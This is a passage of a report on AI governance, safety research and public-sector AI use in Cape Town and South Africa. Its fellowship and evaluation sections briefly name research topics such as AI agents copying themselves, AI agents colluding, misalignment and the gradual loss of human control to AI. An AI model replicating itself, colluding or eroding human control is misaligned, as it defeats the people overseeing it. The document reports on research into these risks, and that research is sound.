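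The most useful attempt to connect the two approaches comes partly from the Hub. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) keep the focus on severe harm from frontier models but ask whether it could arise in Africa in ways that Western tests overlook. They count a harm as critical if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs a country 5% of its GDP.

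The second threshold, 5% of a country's GDP, is an important change from OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds of hundreds of billions of dollars. Those amounts are more than most African countries produce in a year, so an AI failure could ruin one of those economies without counting as a catastrophe. For a country with a GDP of $20 billion, the 5% threshold is $1 billion.

Ireri and colleagues find the routes by looking for places where a hazard, a vulnerability and people's exposure to both coincide. For example, if a country's hospitals, payments and power grid all depend on one fragile network that a frontier model helps to run, an error that engineers elsewhere would contain could spread from one service to the next. They classify the risk as severe only if AI is a necessary magnifier of the danger and the harm comes too suddenly for people and governments to cope. For research teams with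 little money or expertise, they recommend open tools, shared results and testing in tiers.

They also consider misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend. They conclude that Africa probably has no special form of it. African conditions are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere, because models are used there in languages and situations unlike those in their training data. Developers abroad therefore have a self-interested reason to care about tests done in Africa.

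This approach is a better starting point for a small institute than the five-part plan because it shows which risks to test first. But its suddenness requirement excludes most of what worries Orembo, such as a credit model that shuts informal workers out of finance over many years. The Hub's register of harms could cover some of those cases if it uses a separate definition.

### AI Safety South Africa

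AI Safety South Africa, a separate training and research organisation in Cape Town, works mainly on the narrower agenda. It holds its events at Innovation City, a shared workspace in the Gardens district. In mid-2025 it offered 12-week courses in AI governance and in alignment, the technical work of making systems do what people intend. Students could attend online or in Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg or Pretoria. Speakers at its *Community Update & Lightning Talks* covered cheaper ways to test whether an AI agent could copy itself, and what South Africa might borrow from the EU's AI Act.

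Its largest known project is a research fellowship in early 2026, which it ran with UCT and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people. The UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) offered 12 researchers three months in Cape Town, with flights, accommodation and $3,000 a month. One topic was how to stop AI agents from colluding, which is close to Shocklab's work on systems that learn together. Another was "gradual disempowerment", the possibility that people slowly lose control of their institutions as AI takes over more decisions. This is a concern about advanced AI, but it is similar to arguments made in Cape Town about dependence on foreign technology.

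The two safety communities have different funders. Aid agencies fund the Hub. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the fellowship was funded by that foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which support work on risks from advanced AI. The communities do have some contact, since UCT takes part in both and AI Safety South Africa has held a reading group on the African agenda.

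PIBBSS, a research organisation that helped with the first fellowship, scheduled another in Cape Town for November 2026 to February 2027. The Cape Institute for Safe AI, a non-profit that runs similar courses and fellowships, offers desks on nearby Kloof Street. Visiting fellows may leave after three months, so how much these programmes add to the region's research depends on how many fellows stay or start projects that local researchers continue.

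### Stellenbosch and Muizenberg

Stellenbosch University, about 50 kilometres east of Cape Town, has a School for Data Science and Computational Thinking. The school's best-known result is in genetics, where its Centre for Epidemic Response and Innovation was part of the network of South African laboratories that identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021.

At Stellenbosch, the Policy Innovation Lab studies AI governance and digital transformation. In March 2026 it held a workshop with AI Safety South Africa where researchers, including the visiting fellows, presented work on safety, cooperation between AI systems, and governance.

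The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) has trained graduates from across the continent in the suburb of Muizenberg since 2003. Students on its one-year master's programme live in the same building as their tutors and take short, intensive courses from visiting lecturers. Scholarships cover the costs. AIMS South Africa also offers a master's in AI for science, funded by Google DeepMind. The separate African Master's in Machine Intelligence, funded by Google and Facebook, began at the AIMS centre in Kigali. The Muizenberg institute teaches mathematics, not policy, so it contributes to AI governance indirectly, by training people who could run the tests that the Hub wants.

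### How other African cities compare

South Africa has two of AI4D's 12 laboratories, so the programme's technical research is spread widely, and UCT stands out only for having the first lab on governance. The network covers only sub-Saharan Africa, so this count leaves out Cairo. The American University in Cairo runs an observatory on responsible AI for the Middle East and North Africa, much like the Center's African one.

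Authorship is another rough measure. The African agenda has 25 authors, nine of whom gave the Center, Research ICT Africa or UCT as their institution. Four came from Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Kumasi, Ghana, and three from the Human Sciences Research Council, which has its head office in Pretoria. The Center's staff are heavily represented in that count because the Center led the project.

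The study of severe risks has nine authors, five of whom belong to the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi. Four of those five also list the Hub as an affiliation. Shock is the only author with a post in a UCT department. Some of the Hub's most original work therefore depends on researchers from Kenya.

Nairobi is also well ahead in government involvement. When Segun and colleagues wrote, Kenya was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and the only African country where the index's first edition had found safety work by both government and other groups. Kenya's communications regulator has since set up a sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications during trials. Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, says the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier models. She would rather have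 one regional institute under the African Union than a separate one in every country.

Universities in Pretoria and Johannesburg host the Center's other courses, and the University of Pretoria's AI initiative and the Center both belong to a network of 15 organisations on trustworthy AI in the Global South. Kigali's strength is in technical training and computing. Carnegie Mellon University has a campus there, and two of the university's researchers worked on the study of computing power by Manouan and colleagues. A new foundation also launched in Kigali, with seed money from Cassava Technologies, to give African researchers access to computing power, according to ITWeb Africa's *AISCA launches to close Africa's AI compute gap*. UCT has much the same aim. At the February roundtable, Thigo advised African countries to "stop competing" over who builds the best data centres.

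## What do Cape Town's AI companies and its provincial and city governments do?

Zindi, the region's best-known AI company, runs online contests that give graduates of the local universities real problems to practise on. The Western Cape Government and the City of Cape Town, the metropolitan municipality, are mainly users of AI. Between them they run clinics, traffic enforcement and a large camera network, and so far they have done more to adopt technology than to set rules for it.

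### How a Zindi contest works

A company, charity or government brings Zindi a problem and some data, and anyone registered on the site can try to build the best model. Mexico's statistics institute, for example, has used it for contests on detecting human settlements and mapping vegetation, according to Lee (2024), in *Partnerships to Accelerate Solving Global Challenges*.

In an invented contest of the same kind, the organiser has 10,000 satellite images, and its staff have already marked which ones show a settlement. Entrants get 7,000 images with the answers and 3,000 without. They train their models on the first group and upload predictions for the second, which the platform checks against the withheld answers. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows scores on perhaps 900 of the 3,000 images. Scores on the other 2,100 decide the final ranking and the prizes. An entrant who uploads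 dozens of versions can end up fitting the 900 by luck, so a model that leads the leaderboard with 93% may drop to 89% on the other images and lose to one with more consistent scores.

A competition is a cheap way to compare many approaches, but whether it finds a useful model depends on the measure the organiser chose. Suppose that one in 20 of the images used for final scoring shows an informal settlement, with roofs unlike those in most of the training data. A model that got half of these images wrong would lose only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy and could still win. The organiser could prevent this by deciding beforehand to score informal settlements separately. Nobody has to use the winning model, either, and it may be too slow or expensive to run every day.

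Zindi mostly publishes figures about its size. It had over 34,000 members when it raised money in 2021, according to TechGist Africa, and over 70,000 users by October 2024, 28% of them women. A later company profile, MWC Barcelona's *Zindi*, puts the network at 100,000. These self-reported figures don't show how many people still enter contests or how many winning models were put into use. A better guide to its standing is an outside count of 107 data science contests held on 24 platforms worldwide in 2020, which found that 13% ran on an African-based platform, the third-largest share.

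Members who don't win get no money, but they gain practice and a public record of their skill. Zindi says that one in five users in a recent survey said they had found a job in data science or AI because of their profile. People who found jobs were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the true share may be lower.

That record of skill is also part of the business. According to iAfrica, the company runs two or three hackathons a month, has a hiring marketplace, and offers clients training and custom AI systems. Its partners include Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft, and governments including those of Togo and Saudi Arabia. StartupList Africa records only one investment round with a disclosed amount, which raised $1 million in December 2021. The San Francisco firm Shakti led the round, and three other investors joined.

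Zindi is less of a Cape Town company than its reputation suggests. Celina Lee, Megan Yates and Ekow Duker founded it in South Africa in 2018, but its official headquarters are in the United States and its staff work around the world, according to Barraza's *A Workforce of 85,000 International Data Scientists*. It remains active in African policy circles. News items collected by Unreasonable Group, a network for growing companies, show it supporting a declaration on internet access in Abuja in July 2026.

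### Start-ups and the cluster

Aerobotics has closer ties to the region. James Paterson and Benji Meltzer founded it in Cape Town in 2014 to sell crop measurements to fruit growers. A drone photographs an orchard, and the company's software identifies each tree, estimates the size and health of its canopy, and flags missing or unhealthy trees. Growers can also photograph fruit with a phone to estimate its size before harvest. In 2021 the company raised $17 million in a round led by the South African investor Naspers Foundry. Its models raise fewer concerns about rights than systems used on patients or drivers, although growers may well ask who else can use their orchard data.

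Efforts to promote the region as a technology centre go back at least to 2009, when Vinny Lingham and Justin Stanford started the Silicon Cape initiative to bring founders and investors together. The current official effort is the Western Cape AI Cluster, which the provincial government and the South African AI Association launched in May 2026. It is a three-year partnership to support AI research and business, and to make the province a "globally significant AI hub". iAfrica presented the cluster as a province moving ahead while national policy stalled. But the cluster promotes an industry, and it can't fill the gap left by the failed national policy, which is a lack of rules on what people may do with AI and who is responsible for harm.

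### The national policy and its invented sources

South Africa has no law specifically on AI. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a policy framework in August 2024, received 32 submissions on it, and then wrote a full draft policy. Cabinet approved the draft for public comment, and it appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April 2026.

Sixteen days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft AI policy after News24 found that academic sources in its reference list did not exist. At least six of the 67 entries were at issue, according to TechCentral. Malatsi said that officials had most likely included AI-generated citations without checking them, and that this had damaged the credibility of the whole draft (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). By late May the department had suspended two officials while it investigated.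 Malatsi later said that his side had given the department very robust feedback from the first draft onwards (Schutters, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, 2026), so several rounds of review had evidently missed the problem.

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) contained fake references, but they don't prove that its proposals were bad. It proposed an AI Ethics Board, ombudsperson structures, and AI hubs and supercomputers for small companies. Under the policy, the government would first publish draft rules against unacceptable risks, then regulate high-risk uses, and finally carry out the rest in 2027/28.

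Timcke, Schroeder and Haller of Research ICT Africa in Cape Town had already found a more serious weakness in the earlier framework. In *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, they objected that it didn't say who was responsible for what, how departments would coordinate or where the money would come from. The framework proposed a platform for consulting interested groups without saying who would sit on it or how it would make decisions. They also thought it neglected the cost of getting online, the control of AI hardware by a few foreign firms, and the risk that specialists trained in South Africa would leave. They praised its emphasis on evidence-based policymaking, though that praise seems odd after the events of April 2026.

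The draft policy answered only some of this. It named new bodies but divided the work among departments according to their existing mandates, and it left designing the institutions and finding funding to the second year. The department deliberately kept much of the wording open-ended so that outside experts could help settle the definitions. That is defensible in a consultation draft, but it means the questions about responsibility and money would have stayed largely open even if the references had been flawless.

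Malatsi then appointed a panel of seven experts. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa is the only member listed with a Cape Town institution. The chair, Benjamin Rosman, is at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, and two other members work at the University of Pretoria and the national research council, the CSIR.

Gillwald's influence has clear limits because the panel only advises the department, which writes the policy. According to *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026), the panel may assess the withdrawn draft's positions, recommend changes and supply real sources to replace the invented ones. At the end, it gives an opinion on whether the new draft reflects its advice and whether serious concerns remain. That opinion could give the panel some leverage, particularly if it became public, but the mandate as reported doesn't require publication.

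The timetable has slipped too. In May the department aimed to take a revised policy to cabinet by November 2026 and to the public by January 2027. By late October the cabinet date had moved to March 2027, with public comment to follow (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). On 24 November TechCentral reported that the officials rewriting the policy had told members of parliament they had no mandate to brief them (*Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026). The parliamentary committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. A final policy therefore looks unlikely before the second half of 2027, and binding rules would take longer.

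### What a province and a city can decide for themselves

The Constitution lets provinces and municipalities act on some matters in the meantime. Provinces share responsibility for health care with the national government. Municipalities can pass by-laws on local matters such as traffic and parking, if they don't conflict with national or provincial law. The main police service is national, but a city can run its own metropolitan police department, as Cape Town does.

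National laws also apply to AI without mentioning it. The Protection of Personal Information Act covers the data that public bodies collect and restricts decisions that seriously affect people and are based solely on automated profiling. The Promotion of Access to Information Act lets people request official records. A resident could use it to ask how a city algorithm works, but would first have to know that the algorithm exists.

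Neither the Western Cape government nor the City of Cape Town could write a general AI law for companies in Cape Town. But even without a national AI policy, either could tell its own staff which AI systems they may buy, require tests before purchase, and publish a list of the systems in use.

### The province's policy for health care

In 2025 the Western Cape Government approved its first policy framework on AI, which covers public health care. The provincial health minister set out its five principles in *South Africa charts an ethical path for AI in public services* (Wenger, 2025). AI must serve the public good, avoid harm, remain under human control and not discriminate, and citizens should know when the government uses it, why, and who is accountable.

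The framework is adopted policy but not legislation, so a patient who suffers harm would still have to rely on data protection law, medical negligence or the Constitution. The law firm Michalsons reads the framework as leaving the final decision to people and requiring developers to make sure patients and staff understand when AI is in use. The firm criticises the apparent lack of explicit cybersecurity rules, since an attack on a diagnostic tool could endanger patients.

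One AI system was already in use when Wenger wrote, at four clinics in Khayelitsha, Cape Town's largest township. Staff photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and the system estimates the probability that a patient has diabetic retinopathy and indicates how severe it is. The disease can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms. Staff book urgent cases directly with an eye specialist at the district hospital, while other patients stay in the care of their clinic.

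The case for this is strong where specialists are scarce, because the realistic alternative for many patients is a long wait or no screening. But human control protects patients from false alarms better than from missed disease. A specialist examines the people whom the tool flags as urgent and can correct a false alarm. If the tool misses the disease, the patient goes home, and a specialist may never see the image unless the clinics recheck a sample of the negative results. Wenger doesn't give the most useful figure, which would be the share of serious cases that the tool misses among Khayelitsha's patients. She mentions a reduction of more than 70% in medical errors in East African pilot projects, which she doesn't identify. Those projects concerned decision support, so the figure is weak evidence about eye screening.

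There is less evidence of government AI use outside health care. The Provincial Treasury set up a data centre that uses machine learning to improve accountability in procurement, according to a statement by the DA (2022), the party that governs the province. In May 2025 the provincial cabinet approved wider use of a digital case system for social workers, Creamer Media (2025) reported, though the system may not use AI. At a Geneva summit in August 2026, the infrastructure department presented its use of data and "responsible" AI in planning, according to *Taking Western Cape infrastructure innovation to the global stage* (Simmers, 2026). The health framework was not written for any of these uses, although a procurement model that flagged the wrong supplier could do real damage to a small business.

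### The City's cameras

The City of Cape Town has put far more into surveillance technology. Cape Business News reported that the mayor, Geordin Hill-Lewis, had announced a three-year budget of R860 million, about half of it for number-plate recognition, radios, IT and a digital command system called EPIC (Emergency Policing and Incident Command). EPIC has been running since 2016. It takes in emergency calls, camera alerts and sensor readings, sends the nearest suitable team and records the incident. The City has also begun using its past records to identify crime hotspots and decide where to send officers.

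A committee of the provincial parliament visited the control centre in February 2026. Its report, in the Western Cape Provincial Parliament's *Announcements, Tablings and Committee Reports* (2026), and a later City of Cape Town statement, *City fast-forwards to 3 000 body-worn cameras* (2026), together show what the City already uses and what it has tested or only plans.

| System | Status in 2026 | Scale |
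|---|---|---|
| City-owned CCTV | In use | 1,169 cameras |
| Number-plate recognition | In use | 450 cameras in the CCTV network, plus 530 vehicles |
| Body-worn cameras | In use | 2,250, with 750 more on order |
| Drones and gunshot sensors | In use | Numbers not given |
| AI camera for traffic offences | Tested | One camera |
| AI analysis of CCTV footage | Planned | Not given |
| By-law on private camera networks | Planned | Not given |

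Number-plate recognition is the clearest case of automated recognition in daily use. Software reads each passing plate and compares it with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. Together with CCTV, it supported 943 arrests between 2023 and 2025, or roughly one a day. The academic article *Data-Driven Crime-Fighting* also finds that the technology has increased crime detection and arrests. But arrests are an incomplete measure. City officials told the committee that weak investigation and prosecution, which are national responsibilities, keep conviction rates down, and that the police service doesn't share live data with the City. This may be true, but it also lets the City credit its cameras with the arrests and blame others for the low conviction rates.

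Analysing footage with AI would be a bigger change than adding cameras. The committee's report lists 144 surveillance staff in one place and 1,444 in another. If the smaller figure is right and the staff work in three or four shifts, each person on duty has more than 20 cameras to watch. Software that alerted staff to unusual activity would save a lot of effort. It would also determine which people an officer looks at, and its mistakes could mostly affect neighbourhoods where the City has placed the most cameras.

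Some current uses are contentious. The drones that find wildfires also map illegal land occupations, which puts some of the city's poorest residents under surveillance in a dispute over housing. Timcke and colleagues wanted the national framework to include strong rules on protecting data and collecting no more than necessary. Their argument applies equally to a city that holds over 1.8 petabytes of video.

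The City has been more careful with traffic cameras. It tested a single AI camera that can detect drivers who hold a phone, don't wear a seatbelt or cross a solid white line. A person would check every image before the City issued a fine, a City spokesperson told EWN (*Texting and driving?*, 2026). This check is essential because a camera that scanned 20,000 cars a day and wrongly flagged one in 200 would flag 100 innocent drivers daily. The City has no plan for a rollout, according to African News Agency's *Cape Town trials AI cameras to detect seatbelt and cellphone violations*, and Cape Town Etc reported that any next step depends on guidance from the national head of prosecutions.

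The City of Cape Town's rules for cameras are much older than the technology. Its *Regulation of External and Privately Owned CCTV Cameras on City Property Policy* (2014), a council policy that was due for review in June 2016, covers cameras that outsiders install on City property. The committee warns in its report that private number-plate networks could be misused. The planned by-law is meant to prevent this and, unlike a policy, could bind private security companies.

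The City also has a data strategy, which it attached to a request for information from suppliers (City of Cape Town, 2024). Such a strategy guides staff but gives residents no enforceable rights. The City does not appear to have adopted an AI policy. At the end of August 2026, the only new council policy on its *Policies, by-laws and publications* page dealt with staff accountability.

### Do the local governments use local research?

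Neither government appears to publish a register of its algorithms, and the Center's index found no African country that requires such disclosure. A first version would not take much work. The City could list its number-plate recognition, gunshot sensors and EPIC's hotspot analysis, and the province could list its eye-screening tool and procurement model. Each entry could give the supplier, the purpose, the data used, any test results and an official to contact. The health framework already provides, in principle, for giving citizens most of this information. For policing, the City could disclose error rates without revealing camera locations.

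There is also no documented case of the province or the City commissioning Research ICT Africa or the Center to assess an AI system or draft a policy. Their documented links with academic institutions are looser. The premier, Alan Winde, chairs a skills council that includes academic institutions and discussed AI in April 2025, according to the Western Cape Government's *Premier Alan Winde on impact of artificial intelligence and skills development* (2025). The University of Cape Town is one of the partner camera networks in the City's surveillance system, but this is a security arrangement unrelated to its AI research.

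The institutes' ties to the national government are closer. Besides Gillwald's seat on the panel and the Center's work on the national strategy, Stellenbosch's Policy Innovation Lab held a discussion on AI in government with the Presidency in March 2025. Rachel Adams spoke there alongside policy heads from Microsoft, Meta and Google (Policy Innovation Lab, *AI in Government Briefing Note*, 2025).

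Funding may explain part of this pattern, since the institutes' donors pay for work on national and continental policy and have little interest in a city's camera by-law. But the institutes' expertise is relevant to both the City and the province. In August 2026 Research ICT Africa published policy briefs on governing AI-enabled surveillance in Africa and on how public procurement shuts small African firms out of AI markets. The City is planning a by-law on such surveillance, and the province is trying to build an AI industry that would benefit if procurement were more open to small firms.
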